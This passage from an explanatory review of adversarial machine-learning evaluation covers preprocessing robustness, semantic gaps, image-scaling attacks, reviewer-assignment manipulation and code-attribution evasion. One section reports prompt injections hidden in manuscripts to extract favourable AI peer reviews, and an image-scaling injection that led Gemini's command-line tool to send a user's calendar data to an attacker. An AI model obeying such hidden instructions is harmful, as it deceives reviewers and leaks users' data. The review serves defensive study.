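| A filter checks email for phishing | The intended victim | Yes, immediately |
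| A filter looks for pirated sports broadcasts | Viewers who want to watch | No, they tolerate obvious changes |
| A camera checks faces while guards watch | The guards | Yes |
| A stolen phone checks its owner's face | Nobody but the thief | No |

An audit helps only if people notice the right files and have time to examine them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered and readers flag texts at the rates in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. They would flag about 60 altered reviews and 2,122 genuine ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. Even if readers often notice an attack in a user study, auditors can still miss it among so many false alarms.

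Analysts can narrow the search if they have other evidence. In the VirusTotal test of DroidBreaker, some scanners still flagged the altered apps. A company that relies on a scanner that missed them might accept the apps, while a company that compares several scanners would have a reason to examine them.

Once an analyst has identified one altered file, the traces left by the tool matter more than how the file looks. If every file from the same tool contains the same placeholder class, the defender can search for that class and find the others, including those that no reader would have suspected. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that if the attacker's procedure does not adapt to the defender's model, the defender can collect the procedure's outputs and train a new model to recognise them. These risks matter to an attacker who sells altered malware as a service, though not to one who needs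 only one success.

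## Robustness to preprocessing and fragile features

A defender who can search for the placeholder class that a transplantation tool leaves behind can also delete it before the model reads the file. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore want an attack to withstand automatic clean-up. Their examples are compression that removes faint pixel patterns from images, filters that remove noise from recordings, and program analysis that removes dead or redundant code. In the optimisation problem, this is the condition that no expected clean-up step A changes the altered object:

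A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A ∈ Λ

An attack is therefore never robust to preprocessing in general, only to the steps in Λ.

### Why an unchanged object is too much to ask

The condition suits a code formatter because formatting a file twice gives the same result as formatting it once. An attacker can therefore run the formatter first and then make only edits that respect its rules. Quiring describes the same approach for macros. The attacker expands them all before working out any edits, so the defender's own expansion changes nothing.

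Noise filters and lossy compression, by contrast, alter almost every picture, attacked or not. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) measured such alterations by the L1 distance, which adds up the changes to all pixels. The adversarial pictures differed from the originals by 7.51 on average, and by 18.68 after a trained clean-up model had processed them. The clean-up must therefore have changed the pictures by at least 18.68 − 7.51 = 11.17 on average, which is more than the attack had. Pictures like these fail the literal condition even if the classifier still gets them wrong.

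A weaker condition requires only that the cleaned object still fools the classifier and still works:

f_t(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0 and ⟦A(T(z))⟧^τ = ⟦z⟧^τ, for every A ∈ Λ and τ ∈ Υ

This is closer to Quiring's wording, which says that the attack should not fail if the preprocessing changes.

The two conditions give different results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition, which adds faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes something else. Pierazzi and colleagues list this attack as robust to MP3 compression and added random noise. But MP3 compression discards part of the signal, and adding noise also changes the recording. The attack therefore violates their formula but satisfies the weaker condition.

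Their comparison of eleven attacks seems to use the weaker meaning throughout. Of the eight attacks that take preprocessing into account, five withstand at least one clean-up step. The other three fail against a step named in the comparison, such as removing redundant bytes from a Windows program.

*FAdeML* (2018) shows how an attack on images can meet the weaker condition. Noise filters neutralised most of the established attacks on a classifier for German traffic signs. The paper's new attack includes the filter in its calculation and looks for a perturbation that misleads the classifier after filtering. Some attacks, such as image-scaling attacks, target the preprocessing itself.

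If an email gateway cleans a file and forwards the cleaned version, the malware must still work after cleaning. If the detector cleans only its own copy, the user still receives the original, so the cleaned copy only has to be misclassified.

Any file that meets the literal condition also meets the weaker one, because an unchanged file keeps its score, but this is only guaranteed if the classifier isn't retrained. Suppose Alice wants a system to attribute her code to Bob, whose layout happens to match the formatter's. She formats her file, and a model that recognises Bob by his layout attributes it to Bob. Running the formatter again leaves her file unchanged, so the attack meets both conditions.

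If the defender formats every training file and retrains the model, all authors have the same layout, so the new model has to use other evidence and may well recognise Alice. To detect this kind of failure, an evaluator has to replace f_t in the weaker condition with f′_t, the attack objective for a model retrained on cleaned files.

### Layout, templates and fonts

Alice's attack relies on a fragile feature, one the model uses but an attacker can easily change and a defender can easily remove. Models learn such features because ordinary training favors any feature that separates the classes, even if it is easy to fake.

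Programmers differ in how far they indent, where they put curly brackets and whether they use tabs or spaces, so an attribution model can learn to tell them apart by these habits. A formatter such as clang-format removes these differences. Quiring found that layout features have only a marginal effect on attribution accuracy, so a defender loses little by formatting every file.

Coding templates are harder to spot. Researchers often evaluate attribution systems on programs from Google Code Jam, a programming competition where participants tried to solve tasks quickly. According to Quiring, participants reused personal templates across tasks and often included unnecessary macros. A participant might define FOR(i, n) as shorthand for a loop header and paste that definition into every solution.

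A model trained on these programs can learn to recognise the template instead of the programmer's style. An attacker then needs to change only a few lines to mislead it. Expanding the macros removes this shortcut, because it replaces each macro with the code behind it and drops unused definitions.

The defender may lose some accuracy on competition programs and some real information, since using macros is part of a programmer's style. But the lost accuracy was partly misleading, because someone who pastes a template into every competition entry may not use it at work, where an attribution system would still have to recognise them.

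In the third case, the attack exposed the fragile feature. After attacking PDF malware classifiers, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) discovered that the presence of font objects had strongly influenced the result. A font object specifies how a PDF reader should draw text and does not normally affect whether a file is harmful. The classifiers had learned a difference between malicious and benign training files that had little to do with what made the malicious ones harmful.

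Pierazzi and colleagues consider this feature easy to remove by preprocessing. The defender can strip the font objects from the copy that the classifier reads, then retrain the classifier. This removes a feature that separated the training files well, so the classifier may make more mistakes on ordinary PDFs until the defender finds better features. It could also miss malware that hides its exploit in a font. If the defender also removed the fonts from the delivered file, recipients might be unable to read it.

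### Permissions and calls that do nothing

Some fragile edits involve features that a detector has good reason to use. Grosse and colleagues attacked Android malware detection by adding single lines to an app's manifest, changing at most 20 features. The permissions in a manifest determine what an app is allowed to do, so a model can reasonably learn from them. The detector is vulnerable because it gives a permission the same weight whether or not the app uses it.

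Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender can detect unused permissions and manifest entries for classes that do not exist. To check whether a class exists, the defender only has to look it up in the app's code. Finding an unused permission takes more work because the defender has to know which system functions require it and find every call to them.

Malware can hide a call that needs a permission by using reflection, which looks up a function by name while the program runs. A clean-up tool that misses the call would delete the permission as unused, which could help the attacker by removing evidence that the detector needs. Honest developers also forget to delete permissions, so a defender who flags every app with an unused one will raise false alarms. Ignoring unused permissions avoids these false alarms.

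Rosenberg and colleagues attacked classifiers that learn to detect malware from the sequence of system calls a Windows program makes while it runs. The attack inserts calls that alter the sequence but achieve nothing, such as a request to read zero bytes.

Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that, before the sequence reaches the classifier, the defender either recognise the known tricks or drop every call that did no real work. To drop these calls, the defender has to record what each call received and returned, not only its name. The filter can also drop calls from benign programs, since a program that reads an empty file gets zero bytes too. A list of known tricks takes less effort but works only until attackers find a new one.

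The attack also leaves a trace in the import address table, which a Windows program uses to find system functions. It redirects entries in this table to insert the calls without the program's source code. Malware authors use the same technique, so a defender could treat unusual entries as suspicious without examining the call sequence.

Despite these weaknesses, Pierazzi and colleagues list the attack as robust to the removal of redundant code, undeclared variables and unlinked resources. It withstands these steps because the calls it adds are executed. They claim that their own transplantation attack also withstands the removal of instructions that have no effect, and they base this on the always-false conditions around the added code.

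The transplanted slices sit behind always-false conditions and never run, so a defender who runs the app and keeps only the code that ran would remove them. But this would also remove malicious code whose trigger had not occurred during the run.

A defender who removes unused permissions and idle calls deletes something the attacker added, whereas reformatting changes a feature that every file has. The term "absent artifacts", from Cortellazzi and colleagues' list of constraints, fits the attacks on permissions and calls better than those on layout or fonts.

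### Why a stronger attack avoids fragile features

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that fragile features are usually the first to change when someone improves a model, so a stronger attack does not rely on them.

Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of +1.2 and flags everything above zero. One attacker evades the detector by adding two unused permissions that contribute −0.7 each, which brings the score to −0.2. Another gets the same score by replacing a suspicious function call with a different call that does the same job.

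The defender then changes the detector to ignore unused permissions, without changing its weights. The first app's score returns to +1.2, and the detector catches it. The second app's score stays at −0.2, because its new call is part of the working program and no clean-up step can simply delete it. To catch this app, the defender has to treat the two functions as equivalent or find other evidence that the app is malicious.

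The first attack succeeded because the detector lacked one check, so its success rate is little evidence of how well it would work against the next version. The problem that the second attack exposed is more likely to persist, because it lies in how the detector represents behaviour.

This argument assumes that defenders repair fragile features early. Pierazzi and colleagues support the assumption with examples, not data on how detectors change over time. The assumption is convincing for code layout, where an existing tool can make the repair with almost no effect on accuracy, but less convincing where the repair requires difficult program analysis or removes useful evidence.

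An attack that fails after the repair can still have helped the defender, as happened with the font objects. Pierazzi and colleagues recommend examining preprocessing to find fragile features.

### Whether detectors clean their input

In DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues reject robustness to preprocessing as a strict requirement. They argue that such preprocessing is harder to build than earlier papers suggest, because a tool that only reads an app's code has to recognise unreachable code, reflection and callbacks (functions that the Android system itself calls). They also claim that no learned malware detector has implemented it so far, so edits that it could remove in theory still work in practice.

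They are right that the problem is hard. Turing's result also means that no procedure can decide for every program whether a given line will ever run.

A practical tool therefore cannot avoid both kinds of error. One that deletes only code it can prove unreachable will keep code behind a well-disguised false condition, while one that deletes everything it cannot show to be reachable may delete malicious code that Android starts through a callback.

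Their claim about existing detectors has less support, since they cite only DREBIN and MaMaDroid, from 2014 and 2017. The claim does fit a more recent classifier, described in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026), which works on graphs of an app's code, including code that never runs. It filters out standard libraries and common third-party packages, which account for much of the unreachable code. This filter is not designed to catch code that an attacker adds, and the study did not measure how well the classifier withstands such added code.

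*BinCtx* (2025) describes an Android detector, part of which follows the calls that start from an app's active entry points, where Android can begin running it. This part ignores injected code that nothing calls. The feature mapping skips that code without changing the file, so this is not strictly preprocessing, but it has a similar effect on attacks that rely on such code. Another part of the detector uses an image of all the app's bytecode, so it lacks this protection.

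*BinCtx* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, more than 17.6% above that of the best competing detector on altered apps that included injected dead code and manipulated manifests. The apps came from a 2020 study by Li and Li, apparently the one that introduced ADE. Most of the published ADE apps that Scano and colleagues tested did not work properly, so this result is weak evidence about functional malware. The design is also limited because a call behind an always-false condition still appears in the graph, so the detector would probably include the slices that Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted.

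Some clean-up steps are much easier than removing all unreachable code. DroidBreaker marks the components it adds to the manifest as disabled, so Android does not check whether their classes exist. A defender could look up the class of each disabled component and ignore the component if the class is missing. The same lookup would expose some of Grosse and colleagues' additions. The result can be wrong, because an app may load more code after installation, but the defender does not have to predict which lines will run.

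DroidBreaker's other edits would be harder to undo. It encrypts web addresses that the malware needs and replaces direct calls with reflection, so a clean-up tool cannot just delete the altered parts. Scano and colleagues add that techniques from earlier attacks could harden their edits against preprocessing. Their objection is therefore about what an evaluator should require, and it does not establish how many of DroidBreaker's successful attacks would still work against a few simple checks.

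### Testing the current system and the repaired one

The disagreement shrinks once an evaluator asks separately whether an attacker can evade the current system and whether the weakness would remain after an obvious fix.

Scano and colleagues have the better argument about today's risk, because only the preprocessing that the system actually uses matters to it. If a detector counts unused permissions, an attacker can exploit them, and an evaluator who excludes such attacks will underestimate the risk.

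Pierazzi and colleagues' condition addresses the other question, but the answer depends on which repairs count as obvious. A repair could reasonably count as obvious if a tool for it exists, runs fast enough for normal use and leaves detection of unaltered files largely intact. Code formatting meets this test, but removing all unreachable code and nothing else does not, because nobody can build a tool that does it.

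An evaluator also has to repeat the attack against the repaired system, not just run old adversarial files through it. An evaluator who tested the noise filters in *FAdeML* only on old files might have concluded that they solved most of the problem, but an attack that took the filters into account still succeeded. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* warns that an attacker who knows the full system, including its clean-up step, can adapt to it.

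The table gives invented results for 100 malicious apps that a detector recognised before anyone altered them.

| Test | Apps that evade the detector | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered apps against the current detector | 90 | The risk today |
| The same altered apps against the repaired detector | 15 | How many existing files would survive the repair |
| Newly altered apps against the repaired detector, by an attacker who knows about the repair | 70 | How much of the weakness remains |

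Here the repair stops 75 of the original attack's 90 successful apps, which shows that the attack relied heavily on fragile features. An attacker who adapts can still evade the repaired detector with 70 apps, so the detector is not safe. If adapting had left the attacker with only 15 successful apps, the same number that the original attack keeps after the repair, then the repair would have closed most of the weakness that this attack exploits. The defender would then have to weigh that gain against any additional false alarms and any unaltered malware that the repaired detector misses.

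## Semantic gaps between the model's view and the application's view

Every file that a classifier checks has at least two readers: the pipeline that extracts features for the model, and whoever or whatever uses the file, such as a PDF viewer, an operating system or a person looking at a picture. A semantic gap exists where the two readers find different things in the same file. An attacker can use content that only the pipeline reads to change the label while the file behaves as before, or hide harmful content from the model in a part of the file that only the application reads.

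The fifth constraint excludes attacks that depend on a semantic gap, so a valid example must still fool the model after the defender has made the model and the application interpret the input the same way.

### How the two readings come apart

Quiring describes several ways in which a pipeline can differ from the application.

| What the pipeline does | Example | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
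| It fails to decode some content. | A PDF file may write a character as a hexadecimal code, which viewers understand but a feature extractor may not. | Suspicious words no longer appear among the features. |
| It skips content that the application uses. | The extractor leaves out a part of the file that can hold active code. | The model never receives the malicious part. |
| It includes content that the application ignores. | The extractor reads bytes after the real end of a Windows program. | The attacker can add features typical of harmless files. |
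| It treats different parts alike. | The extractor does not distinguish a program's code from its debugging information. | Edits in a less important part count as much as edits to the code. |

A semantic gap saves the attacker a lot of work, because changing content the application ignores cannot break the file. Quiring notes that participants in evasion competitions looked for these gaps first.

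### Gaps and preprocessing

The preprocessing constraint and the gap constraint both exclude attacks that a better pipeline would stop. An attack violates the preprocessing constraint if cleaning the object undoes the attack, and it violates the gap constraint if it works only when the model and the application interpret the object differently. An attack can violate either constraint without violating the other.

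| Attack | Can clean-up undo it? | Does it need a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words in visible text | Largely, with a spell checker | No, because people see the misspelling too |
| Synonyms in visible text | Hardly | No |
| Bytes appended to a Windows program | Yes, by cutting the file at its real end | Yes |
| Malicious code in a part that the extractor skips | No, because the extractor itself has to change | Yes |

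Preprocessing can also create a gap. If a pipeline shrinks a picture before classifying it, the model's input differs from the full-size picture a person sees.

### PDF content that viewers ignore

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) studied attackers with incomplete knowledge of the classifier. Earlier studies of evasion had often assumed complete knowledge, which Šrndić and Laskov considered unrealistic for a system deployed online. Their attack on PDF malware detection has become a standard example of a semantic gap.

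A simple PDF file has a header, a body with the document's objects, a reference table that lists where each object is, and a trailer at the end. A viewer uses the trailer and the table to find the objects it needs, so it skips anything between the table and the trailer, but the feature extraction includes that content.

Suppose a classifier counts images and scripts. A malicious file with two images and one script has the vector (2, 1). If the attacker describes ten more images in the skipped area, the vector becomes (12, 1), while the viewer still shows the same page and runs the same script. The attacker cannot reduce the script count to zero this way, because the skipped area only allows additions.

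Quiring checks this attack against the constraints. The attack preserves the file's behaviour by design. It is only partly plausible, because the user sees nothing unusual but a security expert who examines the file could find the added content. It is not robust to preprocessing, since a clean-up tool should be able to remove the unused area. It also depends on a gap between the model's view of the file and the application's.

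The attack that evades PDF classifiers by random changes alters objects in the body, which the viewer reads. An extractor that ignores the area before the trailer would still read these changes, so Quiring says the attack involves no semantic gap.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

The image classifier VGG19 accepts only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so an application that uses it has to shrink most photographs first. Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a picture that turns into a different one when it is shrunk. In Quiring's example, a "do not enter" sign becomes a "no parking" sign. A self-driving car that relied on the shrunken picture might drive into oncoming traffic.

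The shrunken picture must match the attacker's target, while the full-size picture must still look like the original. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and its output size but nothing about the model or its training data.

Image-scaling attacks work because many scaling methods ignore most of the picture. For example, nearest-neighbour scaling can shrink a row of 12 pixels to 3 by copying one pixel from each group of four and ignoring the other nine. An attacker who controls the three copied pixels controls the entire shrunken row. If the picture is shrunk by the same ratio in both directions, only one pixel in 16 affects the result, but a person sees all 16.

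In signal processing, this is called undersampling. A method that takes too few samples cannot distinguish a coarse pattern from a fine one that matches it at the sampled points. The attacker adds a fine pattern at those points.

Other methods average several neighbouring pixels. The number they consider along each side is the kernel width σ. If β is the scaling ratio, meaning the old side length divided by the new one, the share r of pixels that affect the result of a square picture is limited by:

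r ≤ (σ / β)²

The table gives this upper limit, capped at 100%.

| Scaling ratio | Kernel width 1 | Kernel width 2 | Kernel width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 25% |

The attack is easiest to hide in the lower left of the table, where few pixels affect the scaled image. The defender's software usually sets the kernel width, but the attacker can often raise the scaling ratio by submitting a larger image.

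Quiring tested this on three widely used software libraries with 600 photographs, each paired with a random target picture of another class. The attack met its first objective if at least one of VGG19's five most likely classes for the shrunken picture was also among its five most likely for the target. It met this objective almost every time, and the lowest rate was 87%, for one method in the Pillow library.

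To test the second objective, Quiring asked 36 people which objects they could see in the full-size pictures. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted the hidden picture. OpenCV and TensorFlow use a fixed kernel width for these methods, while Pillow widens the kernel as the ratio grows, so every pixel contributes and the attacker has to change far more of them.

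### Robust scaling and reconstruction

One defence is to use a scaling method in which every input pixel affects the output, such as Pillow's or area scaling. Area scaling sets each output pixel to the plain average of a block. The other defence is to keep the existing method but first repair the pixels it will use. Quiring's median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of nearby pixels that the scaling method will ignore. To control that median, an attacker has to change about half of the neighbours.

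Quiring tested both defences against the standard attack and against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling | Usually reaches the target class, but people see the hidden picture | Reaches the target class in 0% (bilinear) and 0.83% (bicubic) of cases when it may freely change only two pixels per kernel window |
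| Area scaling | Not applicable | Always reaches the target class, but the hidden picture is always visible |
| Median filter | Never reaches the target class | Reaches the target class only with changes that leave clear traces |

The adapted attacks were Quiring's own best efforts, so a better one may exist. But the theory supports the results, because an attacker who has to change a large share of the pixels can hardly keep the change invisible.

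*Decamouflage* (2020), which proposes detecting such pictures, argues that these preventive defences are incompatible with existing scaling methods and reduce image quality. Quiring's results partly rebut this. The median filter works in front of any scaling method, and VGG19 gave the same prediction for 98.9% to 99.6% of unaltered pictures after filtering. With a faster filter that picks a random neighbour, the figure was only 89.1% to 98.0%. Robust scaling, however, leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, so the network may not recognise the original even though the attack has failed.

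Detection also has drawbacks. A pipeline that rejects images needs a rule for what to do after a rejection, and the detectors Quiring reviewed in 2021 produced false alarms or missed attacks.

Neither preventive defence stops an attacker whose hidden picture looks almost the same as the visible one. That hidden picture could be an ordinary adversarial example, with slight pixel changes. But these changes have to fool the classifier, so the attacker again needs to know something about the model. Closing the gap therefore removes the attack that works on any model, but not ordinary adversarial examples.

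### Papers that choose their own reviewers

Scientific conferences with thousands of submissions use software to find suitable reviewers. Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, showed that an author can manipulate this choice, for example to get a reviewer who doesn't know the field and may overlook mistakes.

They attacked Autobid, an open-source assignment system. It extracts the text of a submission, counts the word stems and uses a topic model to turn the counts into a mixture of topics, θ_x. It does the same for each reviewer's earlier papers, which gives θ_r. The score of reviewer r for submission x is:

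b = θ_r · θ_x

The more their topics overlap, the higher the score. In the simulation, the five reviewers with the highest scores received the paper.

Eisenhofer and colleagues used three levels of edits, two of which depend on a gap.

| Level | Example | What a person reads | What the text extractor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A synonym, a misspelling or an additional reference | The altered text | The altered text |
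| Encoding | A letter replaced with a lookalike from another alphabet | The original word | An unfamiliar word |
| Format | Invisible alternative text attached to a word | The original word | The alternative text |

One study simulated assigning papers to reviewers for a security conference, using its real committee of 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers. The attacker tried to add a reviewer who had narrowly missed selection, remove one of the five selected, or do both at once.

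When attackers had full knowledge of the system and could make unlimited format-level edits, 99.7% of their attacks succeeded. The median attack changed 704 words to add a reviewer and 1,032 to remove one, in papers that averaged 7,649 words. An author could hardly make that many visible changes without ruining the paper, but the semantic gap made them possible by hiding them from readers.

An attacker without access to the system trained substitute models on public papers by the committee members. This attack added the desired reviewer in up to 90% of cases and removed an unwanted one in up to 81%. But the most reliable version, which had to fool eight substitute models at once, changed a median of 7,556 words, nearly as many as an average paper contains.

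The simulation left out conflicts of interest and, in the main experiments, competition between papers for the same reviewer. In a separate test, competition from 200 to 1,000 other submissions lowered the success rate slightly.

### When the extractor reads the displayed page

Eisenhofer and colleagues then closed the gap by replacing the text extractor with optical character recognition (OCR), which recognises letters from an image of the page and so reads roughly what a person would. Every attack that relied on encoding or format failed, while the text-level attacks worked as well as before.

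One experiment tested text-level edits alone, limited to changes intended to be easy for a reader to overlook. An attacker could add up to 30 references, replace up to 25 words with synonyms, introduce up to 20 misspellings and insert a little text from a language model. On 100 targets that needed at most 1,000 word changes, these edits succeeded in 40.75% of cases. With four times the budget, the rate rose to 67.13%. Adding format-level edits brought it to almost 100%.

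The difference between 40.75% and almost 100% shows how much the attack depends on the gap. The 40.75% comes from targets chosen to be fairly easy, so it would probably be lower across all reviewers and papers, but it still means that OCR does not solve the problem.

Twenty-one security researchers, most of them doctoral students, then reviewed one paper each without knowing that some were altered. The altered papers had only text-level and encoding-level edits, since format-level edits are invisible to readers. When asked afterwards, the participants suspected manipulation in one of the 12 altered papers and two of the nine originals. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the share of altered papers that readers would suspect is about 1% to 35%. These results are too limited to show that the edits are undetectable, but they give no sign that reviewers would reliably catch them.

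OCR is also slow. It took 56 seconds per paper, compared with 0.14 seconds for the ordinary extractor. At that rate, 10,000 conference submissions would take about six and a half days on one such machine, though the conference could easily divide the work among several. Faster checks, such as flagging unusual font encodings or removing comment boxes, each address only one trick.

### Hidden instructions for language models

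Authors have since hidden text from human reviewers in real papers. In July 2025, Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* identified 18 preprints with instructions to language models in white or microscopic type. Ten only demanded a positive review, three only told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three prescribed which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. This technique is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the model through a document instead of its user.

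Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers, but considers 18 a lower limit. Authors could insert the text for the review and delete it before making the paper public.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin is not convinced, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as one to review a completely different paper. Journals could use the same gap to set such traps themselves. Lin suggests hiding a request for a particular lookalike character, which would appear in any review that a language model wrote.

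Whether hidden instructions work depends on the model and the reviewer's request, so *Publish to Perish* (2025) set out to test them across models, papers and reviewing prompts. In an experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written reviews, describes tests on 26 rejected papers in which hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial models. In Lin's own trial, however, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

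Lin recommends that journals compare the text extracted from a file with the text that OCR reads from the displayed page. A large difference suggests hidden content. This comparison does not need a list of known hiding tricks, but it depends on how accurately OCR reads formulas, tables and small print.

The check would not catch an author who rewrites the visible text to raise the model's score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Part of that gain may be legitimate, since human reviewers also prefer clear writing. But the survey also describes work that repeatedly revises a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. This is a problem-driven search, and it does not require a semantic gap.

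Image scaling has again created a gap between what the user sees and what the model receives. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures that became readable only after an AI system shrank the pictures. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI service. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. A default setting for a connected service allowed the tool to act without asking. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one, so the user could not see the hidden text.

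Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. A preview closes the gap by changing what the user sees, but only if the user looks at it. The company considers it more important to ensure that text in a picture can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's consent, which limits the damage but doesn't close the gap.

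It also warns against relying on a search for the least vulnerable scaling method, whereas Quiring recommends area scaling and most of Pillow's methods. Quiring's attacks had to hide an entire photograph, while a prompt injection needs only a few readable words, which may require fewer changes. Quiring's results therefore do not show that robust scaling would stop hidden text, and Trail of Bits did not report testing area scaling. Other conversions may have similar weaknesses. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) mentions audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

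### What the attack reveals about the model

When the pipeline shrinks an image of a "do not enter" sign into one of a "no parking" sign, a classifier that answers "no parking" has correctly labelled the image it received. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would succeed even if neural networks were robust against adversarial examples. A more accurate classifier would make the attack more reliable, because it would recognise the hidden image more often. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model's robustness from the attack's success rate, and retraining the model does not fix the scaling step that the attack exploits.

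This argument is weaker for the other cases. The skipped area in a PDF file only lets the attacker add features, and the attack works only if the classifier treats those features as signs of a harmless file. Hidden boxes in a paper allow any change to the word counts, but the attacker must still find changes that mislead the topic model. Misleading it took changes to hundreds of words, which Eisenhofer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is relatively robust, since changing a few words can be enough to fool a neural network.

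Hidden instructions also exploit a weakness in the language model, which Lin describes as an inability to tell a document's content from instructions. An evaluator can separate this weakness from the semantic gap by printing the same instruction in ordinary black type. If the model still follows it, the fault is in the model, and the white type only hid the instruction from people. In the equivalent test for image scaling, the evaluator submits the "no parking" sign openly. The classifier labels it correctly, so this test reveals no fault in the model.

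Which part was at fault makes no difference to the security of the whole system. The user in Trail of Bits' demonstration lost calendar data either way. Quiring insists that a security analysis cover the entire attack surface, including gaps and preprocessing. Excluding them would have made Autobid look far safer than it was.

Eisenhofer and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the levels separately. Their near-100% rate measures the risk for a conference that uses the ordinary extractor, and the 40.75% measures what an attacker can still do with limited edits if the conference switches to OCR. Only the second figure comes from examples that meet the fifth constraint, but a conference chair deciding whether to pay for OCR needs both.

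## One attack on source-code attribution checked against all five constraints

Few published attacks meet both the mandatory constraints and the two recommended ones. Quiring rated ten attacks on programs, PDF files and text, and only two got full marks for semantics, plausibility, preprocessing and semantic gaps. One is the Android transplantation attack, whose practicality Scano and colleagues later disputed. The other is Quiring and colleagues' 2019 attack on code attribution, so one of its designers also rated it. The thesis describes this attack in enough detail to check it against each constraint.

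### Identifying one of 204 programmers

The classifier has to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ program. Quiring and colleagues chose eight challenges from the 2017 Google Code Jam competition and collected the programs of everyone who had solved all eight, which gave 1,632 files with an average of 74 lines. They trained each classifier on seven challenges and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on every challenge once. Because all the programmers had solved the same challenges, a classifier could not identify one by recognising the task.

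The attack targeted two attribution methods. The method of Caliskan and colleagues counts words and syntax-tree patterns in a file and uses a random forest to predict the author from those counts. It named the right author for 90.4% of unaltered files. The method of Abuhamad and colleagues feeds only words into a recurrent neural network and reached 88.4%. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

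The attacker can submit any program and see the score for every author, but does not know the training data, the features or the learning algorithm. An untargeted attack could help a developer hide their identity, and a targeted one could help a malware author blame someone else.

The table summarises how the attack handles each constraint.

| Constraint | Rule for the attack | Check |
|---|---|---|
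| Available transformations | Use only small rewrites that C++ allows. | A compiler front end parses the code for every rewrite. |
| Preserved semantics | Use rewrites designed to keep the program's behaviour. | Run the competition's test inputs. |
| Plausibility | Add no junk code or unusual syntax. | Ask 15 people to spot altered files. |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Do not change the layout. | Format all files and expand macros before training. |
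| No exploitation of a semantic gap | Do not hide features in comments. | No separate experiment |

### Thirty-five small rewrites

The thesis lists 35 transformations, one fewer than the 2019 paper, in five families. The last two columns show how much each family contributed to targeted attacks on the two methods.

| Family | Number | Example | Caliskan | Abuhamad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 5 | Turn a for loop into a while loop | 8.4% | 9.7% |
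| Declarations | 13 | Replace a data type | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Library functions | 9 | Print with `printf` instead of `cout` | 29.9% | 19.6% |
| Templates | 4 | Rename variables to match the target's habits | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove curly brackets | 9.2% | 4.8% |

The template family takes names, included libraries and type definitions from the target author's files. It matters most against Abuhamad and colleagues' method, which relies entirely on words.

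Even a simple replacement can require program analysis. A C++ program may set the number of decimal places once and print numbers much later. To replace `cout` with `printf`, the tool has to find the last statement that set the precision, write that value into the new call, and work out the type of each printed variable.

Quiring and colleagues do not use obfuscation, because readers would notice it and it cannot make a program look like the work of a particular person.

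### One rewrite and the features it moves

The loop that prints the numbers from 0 to 9 shows the effect of a single rewrite. The original declares its counter in the loop head:

```c
for (int t = 0; t < 10; t++) {
    printf("%d\n", t);
}
```

The rewrite moves the declaration to the line above:

```c
int t;
for (t = 0; t < 10; t++) {
    printf("%d\n", t);
}
```

Quiring lists five of the 17 features that this edit changes, starting with the only one the attacker meant to change.

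| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations directly below a for loop in the syntax tree | 1 | 0 |
| References to declared names | 4 | 5 |
| Average depth of these references in the tree | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| Occurrences of `t` in the tree | 4 | 5 |
| Average depth of `int` in the tree | 4.50 | 4.00 |

The number of references rises because `t = 0` used to be part of the declaration and is now a separate assignment to an existing variable. The average depth of `int` falls because the declaration has moved up the tree.

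This rewrite is safe here, but it can break other programs. If a program has two such loops and a tool moves both declarations to the same scope, the program declares `t` twice and no longer compiles. Quiring's tool therefore links each declaration to every use of it. It also tracks the order in which statements can run and where each variable gets its value.

### Whether the altered programs behave the same

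Quiring designed the transformations to preserve behaviour, but some do so only under certain conditions. One replaces a C++ string, which can grow, with an array of 1,000 characters, so longer inputs no longer fit. Quiring acknowledges that the two versions are not strictly equivalent.

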